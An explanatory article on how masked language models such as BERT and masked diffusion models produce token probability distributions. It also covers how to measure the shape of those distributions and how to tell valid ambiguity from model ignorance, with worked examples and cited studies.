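# Masked-token probability distributions: reading their shapes as evidence of what a language model has learned

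## What a masked language model predicts, and how its probabilities are read

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. Given "My dog is ___", it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The probability might be high for "sick", lower for "hairy", and close to zero for "Tuesday". Sorting these probabilities from highest to lowest and plotting them against rank produces a ranked probability curve. Some curves drop steeply after the first word, some slope gradually, and some are nearly level across dozens of candidates. People who work with these models interpret a steep drop as a sign of high confidence, or of the sentence having appeared many times in the training data, and a level curve as a sign of high uncertainty.

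The best-known model of this kind is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its training exercise is a form of the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is by having people fill in its gaps.

### Tokens and BERT's training

BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Common words have their own entries, but the tokenizer splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less" (the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word). Each blank stands for one token, so a single blank can't hold "flightless". The masking also ignores word boundaries. It can hide "##less" and leave "flight" visible, and a sharp peak may then show little more than knowledge of spelling.

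Training needs text and nothing else. A program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to name the original token at each picked position. What the network sees there varies:

- 80% of the time, a special mask token replaces the original;
- 10% of the time, a random token replaces it;
- 10% of the time, the original stays in place.

Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy", where the program has picked "hairy" for prediction. The network usually receives "my dog is" followed by a mask, but it sometimes receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. The right answer is "hairy" in all three cases. Training includes the last two cases, each for 10% of the picked tokens, because the mask token never appears in the ordinary text the model is later given, and training on masks alone would prepare the network poorly for that text. Because any visible token might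 be a random replacement, the network has to keep track of the context at every position. These replacements affect only 1.5% of all tokens, few enough that Devlin and colleagues saw no sign of harm.

In a full-length input of 512 tokens, this recipe picks about 77 tokens and masks about 61 of them. BERT therefore learned from text with roughly one token in eight masked, whereas people probing it usually mask a single word. The training text contained 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and BERT went through it about 40 times.

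### From scores to probabilities

At a masked position, the network produces a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT) and uses it to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

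p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "sick", "hairy" and "apple", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and each point of difference multiplies the ratio of two probabilities by 2.718. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking but raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, so the height of a peak depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so adding a token lowers the probabilities of the others. If a fourth token, "ill", is added to the original three with the same score as "sick", the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.40, although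 the model's prediction about the dog's health has not changed.

### What the training loss rewards

During training, the penalty at each selected position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the original token. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 bit and a probability of 0.09 gives about 3.5 bits. The average penalty over the data is called the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network to lower it.

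Now suppose the same context occurs ten times in the training text, followed seven times by "sick", twice by "hairy" and once by "old". The input is identical each time, so the network has to give one answer for all ten. Its average penalty is

−(0.7 log p(sick) + 0.2 log p(hairy) + 0.1 log p(old)).

| Probabilities for "sick", "hairy", "old" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.01 |
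| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.40 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.16 |

Putting nearly all the probability on "sick" gives the highest loss, because the three occasions when another word is correct add so much to it. The last row has the lowest possible loss. Moving a small amount of probability from "sick" to "hairy" raises the loss in proportion to 0.7/p(sick) and lowers it in proportion to 0.2/p(hairy). If those two ratios differ, a small shift in one direction or the other will lower the loss. No shift helps once 0.7/p(sick), 0.2/p(hairy) and 0.1/p(old) are all equal, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, that happens only at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is convex (it has a single valley), so this point is the minimum. The general result is called Gibbs' inequality. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, cite it as the reason for treating a language model's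 outputs as probabilities at all.

The ideal output in this example spreads probability over several words, with only 0.7 on the most likely one, and further training could not push the loss below 1.16 bits. The "true distribution" that minimises the loss describes only the training text. If seven out of ten documents give the same wrong birthplace for someone, the best available output puts 0.7 on that town.

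Real networks only approximate this minimum. The tally of ten is rarely available, because most contexts longer than a few words occur only once, so the network has to estimate the other possible endings from similar contexts. It also has to use the same limited set of adjustable numbers (110 million in the smaller BERT) for every context. The output step adds another limit. Chang and McCallum (2022), cited by Wagner and colleagues, found that scoring a whole vocabulary from one list of numbers cannot produce every possible distribution. Training also stops when the schedule ends, even if the loss could fall further.

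Wagner and colleagues found a way to expose the error without knowing the true distribution. They hid two neighbouring words and computed the probability of the pair twice, filling the left word first and then the right word first. Say a model gives "San" 0.10 with both words hidden, and "Francisco" 0.90 once "San" is visible. The pair gets 0.09. If the other order gives 0.05 for "Francisco" and 0.99 for "San", the pair gets about 0.05, and at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. All the models they examined were inconsistent in this way, among them RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. Larger masked models came closer to agreement. (Models that generate text from left to right had bigger discrepancies, and there size made things worse.)

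### The models in use in 2025 and 2026

Encoders are networks like BERT that read text in both directions and turn it into a numerical representation. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues call them the workhorse of production language processing in *ModernELECTRA* (2026). Companies use them to classify documents, pick out names and search collections. BERT and RoBERTa are still common points of comparison. Among the newer encoders, *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT, mmBERT, Ettin and LFM2.5-Encoder, the last of which Liquid AI converted from a model that predicts the next word. ModernBERT has versions with 149 and 395 million parameters, according to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), so it is barely larger than BERT. Its design has become the standard base for single-language encoders, as noted in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, and mmBERT extends it to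 more than 1,800 languages.

The training task has changed little since 2018, though masking rates have gone up. The Icelandic encoders in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) had 30% of tokens masked for most of training and 15% for the final part. The popular encoder DeBERTaV3 learned a different task, detecting which tokens a smaller network had replaced. It makes a yes-or-no prediction for each token, so it doesn't produce a probability distribution over the vocabulary.

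Today's large models that, like BERT, output a probability distribution for each masked token are masked diffusion models, which generate text and are trained to fill in masks at many masking rates. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes their training as BERT's with a randomised masking rate. For each text, training draws a rate t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and divides the usual cross-entropy on the hidden tokens by t to make up for the smaller number of targets when t is low. Averaged over all rates, this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the whole text. BERT's fixed 15% rate does not guarantee such a bound.

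To generate text, the model starts from a row of masks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. Like BERT, it produces a softmax distribution over the vocabulary at every masked position. The model has more context for these predictions as the text fills up. Early on, almost nothing is visible and the best output is close to the word frequencies in the training data, so a flat distribution at that stage is not a sign of a weak model.

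*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It was competitive with LLaMA3 8B, a next-word model of the same size. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes models of up to 100 billion parameters, made by converting next-word models. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion family also uses masks, but Google's DiffusionGemma corrupts text by swapping in random tokens instead (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). No diffusion model has yet had as much computing power and data as the leading next-word models.

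### How people read the curve

Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026), in *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling*, give the usual reading of the two extremes in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. When entropy is high and the curve is nearly flat, they take the model to be uncertain because many tokens fit about equally well. They take low entropy, which gives a sharp peak, to mean that few tokens fit and that the model is confident in those few. A smooth decline falls between the two, and people generally read it as a graded preference, where several words would do but some are better than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, the top probabilities might be 0.95, 0.01 and 0.005 for a peak; 0.30, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.07 for a decline; and 0.02, 0.019 and 0.018 for a flat curve, which would keep falling slowly over many more tokens. A perfectly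 flat curve over BERT's vocabulary would give every token a probability of 0.00003, and the curves people call flat in practice are far from that.

Srinivasagan and colleagues tested whether hiding high-entropy tokens trains a model better than hiding tokens at random, as it should if high entropy marks what a model has yet to learn. They took the entropies from an existing BERT, trained new models on Wikipedia articles, and scored them on GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tasks. The full-size model averaged 73.3 points with random masking, 75.0 with the highest-entropy tokens hidden, and 74.8 with the lowest-entropy tokens hidden. High-entropy masking clearly won only in a smaller model, by 74.1 to 71.3. Each score is the mean of two runs. The results suggest that entropy can be useful for choosing training examples, but they are weak evidence that a flat distribution marks a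 gap in learning. Some flat distributions must occur where many words fit, as in the example with "sick", "hairy" and "old", and part of the loss there will never go away.

### Four claims in one reading

When we interpret a sharp peak, we combine four claims that can be true or false independently: few words fit the context, the model is confident, its prediction is correct, and the text appeared often in its training data.

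The claim that few words fit a gap is about the language, so we can check it without a model by asking a hundred people to fill the gap and counting their answers. A peak in the model's distribution will reflect those counts only to the extent that the model's loss is close to its minimum on similar contexts.

A model's confidence can be read directly from the curve because researchers define it from the curve. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) uses the top probability, as many others do. A high peak is therefore high confidence by definition, whatever produced it. In LLaDA2.0, Bie and colleagues deliberately added a second loss that trains the model to be "sharper", because a model that is sure of many tokens at once can write them all in one step. The true distribution may no longer minimize the combined loss, so some of a peak's height in LLaDA2.0 may come from the extra loss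 rather than from the sentence.

The curve alone does not show whether a prediction is correct. Kim and No tested this on long additions, where exactly one digit fits each position. A digit near the left of the answer can depend on a carry that starts far to the right and passes through a long run of columns that each add up to nine. The researchers gave LLaDA 200 sums with a run of 28 such columns and let it fill in its most confident digits first. It got 8.5% of the sums wrong, and its errors included off-by-one digits to which it had given very high probability. When it had to fill in the digits from right to left, it solved all 200. Their small purpose-built models made the same mistake. Given 9 + 5 with no incoming carry, one of them wrote 5 instead of 4, as if there had been a carry. Calibration describes how often high-probability predictions are correct, and it cannot be determined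 from the curve alone.

These sums also show that a model can be confident without exposure, meaning how often a text occurred in the training data. The small models trained on 20,000 additions of 32-digit numbers, so a new pair of such numbers was almost certainly not among them. The models' confidence on new sums came from a familiar local pattern.

Heavy exposure can also produce a slope. If a context occurs a million times, followed by three words in the proportions 7, 2 and 1, more training on it brings the output closer to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A network that gave one of those words 0.95 would have learned the context less well. Peaks also occur in new text. In "She unlocked the front door with her ___", "key" fits better than almost any other word in the vocabulary, whether or not the sentence was in the training data. Wagner and colleagues collected news articles published after their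 models' training data ended, so that memory of the articles could not affect the probabilities.

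## Obtaining a distribution and measuring its shape

Testing any of these four claims starts with the model's full output for one blank, which common software does not show by default. Hugging Face's mask-filling tool, for example, returns only the five most probable tokens unless the user asks for more, and five are too few to measure the shape of the distribution.

### From a sentence to a curve

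The procedure has five steps.

1. Write the sentence out in full, with its usual capital letters and closing full stop.
2. Replace one word with one mask token, after running the tokenizer on the word to make sure that it is a single token.
3. Load the pretrained model with its original output layer, do no further training, and run the sentence through it once.
4. Take the scores at the masked position, apply the softmax over the whole vocabulary at temperature 1, and save every probability together with its token.
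5. Sort the probabilities from highest to lowest and plot them against rank, once on a linear scale and once on a logarithmic scale.

Temperature is a number that divides every score before the softmax. BERT was trained without this division, so a temperature of 1 gives the probabilities that training shaped. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, while a temperature of 2 halves the scores and lowers it to 0.51. Programs that generate text often change the temperature, so a curve taken from one of them can look peaked or smooth for that reason alone.

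A distribution also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) reports that BERT-large's top answer to "Rodmarton is a ___" was "farmer", with a probability of 0.039. When "Nantmor is a village" was added before the prompt, the model gave "village" a probability of 0.755.

The third step can go wrong without an error message. Some published model files leave out the output layer, the part that scores the vocabulary. The software then fills that layer with random weights, so the output is random too, according to Hugging Face's *Summary of the tasks*. It shows a warning about "newly initialized" weights with names that begin "cls.predictions", like the one a user posted in *Models Weights not Initialized*. Someone who misses the warning may mistake random output for a sign that the model is uncertain. A quick check beforehand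 is to mask a word in a well-known proverb and see whether that word gets the highest probability.

### What each plot hides

*Using a Bert model to get the predictability of words*, published by the software group rOpenSci, includes BERT's output for the proverb "The apple doesn't fall far from the ___." BERT assigns "tree" a probability of 0.50, "ground" 0.14 and "sky" 0.12. The probability then drops to 0.018 for "table", and the next six words range from 0.013 to 0.007. These ten tokens total 0.83, and the other 30,512 tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining 0.17.

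On a linear plot, "tree" is far above the rest, "ground" and "sky" form a low step, and everything from "table" onwards is almost flat against the axis. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 look the same, although one is 100 times the other. The tail's total probability of 0.17 is nearly invisible because it is spread over so many tokens.

A logarithmic scale shows ratios. "Tree" is 3.6 times as probable as "ground", but "sky" is 6.6 times as probable as "table", so the largest break on this plot comes after the third word. It is useful to know that three words stand apart from the rest, and this is hard to see on the linear plot. However, the logarithmic plot hides how much probability is involved. A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 takes up the same height as a fall from 0.0005 to 0.00005, and a long tail can take up most of the plot even when one token has a probability of 0.95.

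A list of the top ten or twenty tokens should go beside either plot, because the curve doesn't show which words received the probability. A distribution split among three synonyms can produce the same curve as one split among three incompatible answers.

### Measures of shape

Write p₁ for the highest probability, p₂ for the second highest, and so on. Five measures summarise the curve:

- The top probability is p₁.
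- The gap is p₁ − p₂.
- The entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 14.9 when all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary are equally probable.
- The effective number of choices is 2 to the power H.
- The 90% count is the smallest number of tokens, taken from the top, whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

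Many programs calculate entropy with natural logarithms, which give a smaller number than base-2 logarithms. An entropy of 3 bits is 2.08 in natural units, and raising 2 to that power gives 4.2 choices instead of the correct 8.

Two distributions with the same entropy can have very different shapes. Suppose distribution A gives eight tokens a probability of 1/8 each, and distribution B gives one token 1/2 and sixteen others 1/32 each. In A, the eight tokens contribute 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. In B, the leading token contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits and the other sixteen contribute 16 × 1/32 × 5 = 2.5 bits, which also total 3 bits.

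| Measure | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.47 |
| Entropy | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Effective number of choices | 8 | 8 |
| 90% count | 8 | 14 |

B has a clear favourite and A has none, even though the two predictions are equally uncertain by entropy alone. Despite its higher peak, B also needs more tokens than A to reach 90% of the probability, because the half that is not on the favourite is spread thinly.

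The top probability alone doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. If one token has 0.9 and another has 0.1, the effective number of choices is 1.4. If the same 0.1 is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the effective number doubles to 2.8, while the top probability stays at 0.9 and the 90% count stays at 1. A report should always give the top probability and the effective number together, along with the 90% count to show how many tokens hold most of the probability. Entropy and the effective number are the same measurement on two scales, so one of them is enough. The gap between the top two probabilities is worth adding when the claim is that the model prefers one word to the next most likely one, since a word with 0.45 barely leads if the second has 0.44.

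Real curves vary widely in shape. The next table adds the apple proverb without its full stop and two examples from software documentation, one from Hugging Face and one from MindNLP's *fill_mask*.

| Sentence | First token | Second token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple doesn't fall far from the ___ | "." 0.94 | ";" 0.04 | 0.90 |
| The apple doesn't fall far from the ___. | "tree" 0.50 | "ground" 0.14 | 0.36 |
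| HuggingFace is creating a ___ that the community uses to solve NLP tasks. | "tool" 0.18 | "framework" 0.11 | 0.07 |
| This is a simple ___. | "problem" 0.042 | "question" 0.031 | 0.011 |

The published top tokens are not enough to calculate the entropy of these curves, but the ten values for the proverb with its full stop set limits. The remaining 0.17 of probability adds least to the entropy if it sits on as few tokens as possible, each just below the tenth word, and most if the other 30,512 tokens share it equally. The entropy must therefore lie between 2.9 and 4.7 bits, or about 8 to 25 effective choices, and the 90% count must be at least 20. Because the top ten tokens leave such a wide range, the fourth step of the procedure keeps every probability.

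### Full stops and capital letters

The sharpest peak in the table comes from a missing full stop. When nothing follows the mask, BERT treats it as the last token of the text, which is usually punctuation. "Tree" then gets a probability of only 0.0002 and ranks seventh, behind six punctuation marks, but adding a full stop raises its probability about 3,000-fold. The distortion is obvious from the tokens, but a script that records only the top probability will report 0.94 and high confidence. Adding up the probability on punctuation marks reveals the problem.

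Capitalisation also affects the distribution. A case-sensitive model can split probability between "Apple" and "apple" because they are separate tokens, whereas an uncased model converts everything to lower case first. *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) examines two case-sensitive models, BERT and its smaller copy DistilBERT, after training for search, in which they turn a query into weights over the vocabulary. Only about 0.2% of lower-case input tokens led to capitalised output tokens, and even capitalised input led more often to lower-case output.

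The capital at the start of a sentence can also carry information. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020), capitalising the first word of each test sentence generally made next-word models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, though German showed a small drop. One explanation is that capitalised "The" appears almost only at the start of a sentence, so the noun after it is probably the subject.

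None of these results measures how much the curve of an ordinary pretrained masked model changes, so it's worth testing this on the sentences in question. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), which also studies next-word models, describes a suitable design that changes the case of the letters but keeps every word, punctuation mark and space the same. If the top probability changes, adding together the probabilities of tokens that differ only in case will show whether the model now favors different words or has only split the same word's probability between two tokens.

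### Answers made of several tokens

The probability distribution for a single mask leaves out words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, such as "flightless". Adolphs and colleagues found that only 76.1% of the correct answers in BATS, a test of word analogies, were single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. For the rest, the distribution may have a word fragment near the top, or a sharp peak on a different word that is a single token. Running the tokenizer on every plausible answer beforehand shows which ones will be missing.

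*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that masking one piece of a split word at a time, while leaving the others visible, inflates the word's score. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". In "The traveler lost the souvenir", the whole word is hard to predict, but "so" is easy to predict when "##uven" and "##ir" are visible. Suppose the three pieces get probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 this way. Their product is 0.87, which makes a fairly surprising word look almost certain.

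Kauf and Ivanova compared this method with two others. One masks the current piece and all later pieces of the same word, so the model predicts "so" with none of "souvenir" visible, then "##uven" with "so" visible, and then "##ir" with both earlier pieces visible. With invented probabilities of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.95 for the three pieces, the word's probability would be their product, about 0.006. The other masks all the word's pieces every time, so the model can't use "so" when predicting "##uven".

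The tests used short sentences in which BERT's tokenizer split 19.6% of the words and RoBERTa's split 40.3%. Longer sentences should on average be less probable, but piece-by-piece scoring made sentences with more tokens look more probable. It also greatly overestimated the probability of rare words. Two alternatives corrected these errors: masking the whole word every time, and masking only the current and later pieces. The second worked best because the first penalised split words too heavily.

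Inflated scores from piece-by-piece scoring partly cancel when comparing two sentences that differ only slightly. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammar, the smaller RoBERTa scored the correct sentence higher in 85.4% of pairs with piece-by-piece scoring and 86.7% with Kauf and Ivanova's preferred method. Their method matters more when reading the height of a single peak, because the inflation doesn't cancel there.

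Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, used another score for factual questions in 53 languages. Multilingual BERT has "Hamburg" as one token but splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "##bourg". They used one mask for each piece of the answer and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If "Ham" had a probability of 0.04 and "##bourg" 0.25, the average would correspond to 0.10, whereas their product is 0.01. Averaging keeps answers from scoring lower just because they have more pieces. But the results no longer add up to 1 over all possible answers, so plotting them on the same curve as single-token probabilities would be a mistake.

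### One mask or two

When a sentence has two masks, the model gives a separate distribution for each, and these don't show which first word goes with which second word. Suppose that for "The office is in ___ ___." the model gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each at the first mask, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. The two entropies add up to 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely pairs. Only two of those pairs are real cities, and if they split the probability equally, the entropy of the pair is 1 bit. If the model has learned which words go together, filling in "New" and running it again should give "York" nearly all the probability.

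Adding a second mask sometimes barely changes the prediction for the first. When rOpenSci also masked the full stop in the apple proverb, the probability of "tree" fell from 0.50 to 0.48, and the model still predicted the full stop with probability 0.94.

But different mask patterns can give contradictory probabilities, as in the earlier "San Francisco" example. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) measured this with 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", each set in one shared context. Each set has eight probabilities, one for each word in each pair given its neighbour, and any seven of them determine the eighth. Young and colleagues calculated the eighth from the other seven and compared it with the one RoBERTa gave. The average difference in natural logarithms was 0.84 for the smaller RoBERTa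 and 0.79 for the larger, a factor of about 2.2. A probability of 0.20 obtained one way might therefore be 0.45 or 0.09 obtained another way. They built the sets automatically and expect other sets to give somewhat different figures, but the result is a reason to be wary of a twofold difference between curves from different mask patterns.

They found the same problem in UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model in which one mask can stand for several words. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, two mask patterns led to different answers 14% of the time on average. Combining up to ten patterns and taking the most probable answer often improved accuracy.

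Researchers had not settled on how many masks to use by late 2025. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes scoring text with one mask and with six, then keeping the better result for each task. It also warns that a single mask may underestimate the probability of words split into several tokens, whereas Kauf and Ivanova measured an overestimate. Choosing the number of masks after seeing the results is acceptable for finding a model's best performance, but it is a poor way to measure confidence. Confidence measurements should keep the number fixed and show both curves if they disagree.

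### Restricting the candidates

Researchers often rank only a list of acceptable answers, such as cities for "was born in ___". If they then renormalise the probabilities, they divide each one by the list's total, which changes the values but preserves their order and ratios. The new values can be misleading. For the apple proverb without its full stop, the model assigns 0.94 to a full stop, 0.0002 to "tree" and less than 0.00003 to every other noun. Renormalising over "tree", "ground" and "sky" raises "tree" to more than 0.7 and leaves out the full stop.

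Keeping only the most probable tokens has a similar effect. With the full stop in place, renormalising the top ten tokens raises "tree" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers the entropy from at least 2.9 bits (nearly 8 effective choices) to 1.8 bits (3.5 effective choices). In both cases the remedy is to report the list's total probability before renormalising, which is 0.83 for the ten tokens and about 0.0002 for the three nouns.

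A list is still useful because an open prompt can be ambiguous. Kassner and colleagues noticed that English BERT completed "was born in ___" with cities, while multilingual BERT completed it with years, which are just as grammatical. A list of cities tests both models on place of birth. On answers of more than one token, the average share of correct first choices rose from 0.03 with an open vocabulary to 0.17 with a list. Much of the failure in the open test therefore came from its format, and the 0.03 was a poor estimate of what the model had learned. However, the list only shows which city the model ranks highest when the answer has to be a city.

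Lists also make models with different vocabularies easier to compare. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced *LAMA*, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts for which every model ranks the same 21,000 or so case-sensitive tokens. Without a shared list, a model with a larger vocabulary would have more wrong answers that could outrank the right one. LAMA accepts only single-token answers because longer ones need extra settings. If a candidate is missing from a model's vocabulary, Hugging Face's tool scores the candidate's first piece instead and prints a warning, so a list containing "Hambourg" may return the probability of "Ham".

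### Whole-word masking and fine-tuned weights

Two models with the same design can give different distributions because they were trained differently. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces of a word together during training, so the model gets little practice at completing a word from its other pieces. In *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) trained models on the same 80 billion characters of Chinese text. Each character is a token, and many words have two. They then tested the models on replacing wrong characters in sentences written by learners of Chinese.

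| Training method | Correct, one character masked | Correct, two characters masked |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 67.4% | 20.4% |
| Whole words | 34.8% | 25.7% |
| Both | 59.2% | 26.5% |

Whole-word training halved accuracy on single characters and improved it somewhat on pairs. After further training on tasks such as text classification, all three models performed about equally well, so ordinary benchmark scores would not reveal the difference. Dai and colleagues did not report entropy, but a model that is right half as often on single characters is not fair evidence of what those characters' contexts allow. A model's documentation, and sometimes its name, will show which method its developers used. If the model was trained on whole words, it is safest to mask whole words when testing it. An English word that is a single token should be much less affected, since both methods hide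 it completely.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, can do more damage. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) measured the loss of several fine-tuned versions of BERT on masked Wikipedia text, after retraining the output layer of those whose task had not been mask filling. The loss was 2.12 for the original BERT, 2.93 after training on a question-answering set, and 3.76 after training to label names. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 0.12 to 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. A version trained to rank search results had a loss of 2.06, so the harm depends on the task.

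A low loss does not guarantee that the model has retained the facts it learned. Two versions trained further to fill in masked tokens in new text had lower losses (1.76 and 1.93) than the original but generally did worse on LAMA's factual questions.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) traced the loss of mask-filling ability to the upper part of the network in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then restored the original weights layer by layer from the top. Restoring about 10 layers was often enough to recover the original performance. The damage was much smaller in runs where the model had learned the new task than in runs where training had failed. Because the lower layers stay intact, a fine-tuned model can still produce plausible words at a blank, and its top five tokens may not reveal the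 change. Comparing its output with the original pretrained model's output on the same sentences will reveal it.

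## Telling many valid answers from ignorance when the curve is flat

A flat curve from a correctly loaded model can mean either that many words fit the blank or that few fit and the model hasn't learned which ones. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the toss of a fair coin, where no extra training text or context would improve on a prediction of 50% heads. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with "Vänern is the largest lake in ___". The sentence has essentially one right ending, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries hasn't learned which country is right.

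### Why one curve is not enough

Suppose a model has learned to recognise the names of Nordic lakes, but not where each lake is. If half the lakes in its training text are in Sweden and half are in Finland, the model minimises its loss by giving each country a probability of 0.5 for every lake. A model that has learned everything there is to learn about fair coin tosses also gives "heads" and "tails" 0.5 each. Both curves have the same shape, with 1 bit of entropy and two effective choices.

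When a model can't tell several contexts apart, its best output is the average of their true distributions. Averaging ten sharp peaks on ten different words gives a flat curve over those words, the same curve that a single context with ten equally good answers would give. The list of top tokens doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Mutually exclusive answers can reflect ignorance of a fact, as with "Sweden" and "Finland", or several valid answers, as with "heads" and "tails" for a coin toss. Separating the cases requires a second measurement, using different context, different models or human answers.

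### Adding context

The survey notes that relevant examples in the prompt can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which suggests a simple test: add information and see whether the curve sharpens. The trouble is that context also narrows the set of words that fit. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, quote three sentences from an experiment by Brothers and Kuperberg, all with the target word "glasses":

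- Her mother was adamant that she has to wear ___ in class.
- She looks very different when she has to wear ___ in class.
- Her vision is terrible and she has to wear ___ in class.

Across 216 such sets, people guessed the target word about 1% of the time in the first kind of sentence, 20% in the second and 91% in the third. Their answers to the first kind varied because the sentence left the choice open, not because they lacked knowledge. A model's curve should likewise sharpen from the first kind of sentence to the third.

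The test is more informative when the added sentence contains only what a well-informed reader already knows. For example, "The river Göta älv flows from Vänern to Gothenburg" doesn't help someone who already knows where Vänern is. If that sentence moves a model from a flat curve to a peak on "Sweden", the original curve was flat because the model lacked some knowledge, or at least because the short prompt didn't bring it out. If the curve stays flat, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not know where Gothenburg is either.

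The clue shouldn't contain the answer, since a model can copy it. In the earlier example from Adolphs and colleagues, "Nantmor is a village" raised the probability of "village" for Rodmarton to 0.755, although it gives no information about Rodmarton. Changing the clue to "Nantmor is a river" would show how much of that peak comes from copying. If "river" then becomes the most likely word, most of the peak came from copying.

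### Comparing models trained on the same text

Another test uses several models that differ only by chance. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 models with the design of the smaller BERT, each trained for two million steps on the same books and Wikipedia text, but with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The models should agree when the text clearly determines the answer, but their predictions depend more on these random differences when it provides little evidence.

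*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual way to split the uncertainty. Applied to a group of models, it amounts to

entropy of the averaged distribution = average entropy of the single distributions + disagreement.

Here are two invented pairs of models choosing between two words:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
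| Both undecided | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Opposite favourites | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.98 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

The averaged distribution is 0.50 and 0.50 in both rows, but only the second pair disagrees. By convention, the average entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. To calculate the disagreement among the 25 MultiBERTs on a sentence, we average the probabilities they give each token, compute the entropy of that averaged distribution, and subtract the average of the models' separate entropies.

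The convention fails when all the models lack the same fact. If the training text doesn't include a lake's location, all 25 models may give "Sweden" and "Finland" 0.5 each. The models then don't disagree at all, so the formula counts the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. Strong disagreement is still good evidence that the models haven't learned a stable answer, but agreement on a flat curve is much weaker evidence that many words fit.

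Models can agree because none of them is using the context. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia next-word models throughout training, with five random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, on 4,662 tokens. Between about steps 16 and 256, the models quickly became more alike because they moved from a uniform distribution to the word frequencies of the training text. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, although their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did.

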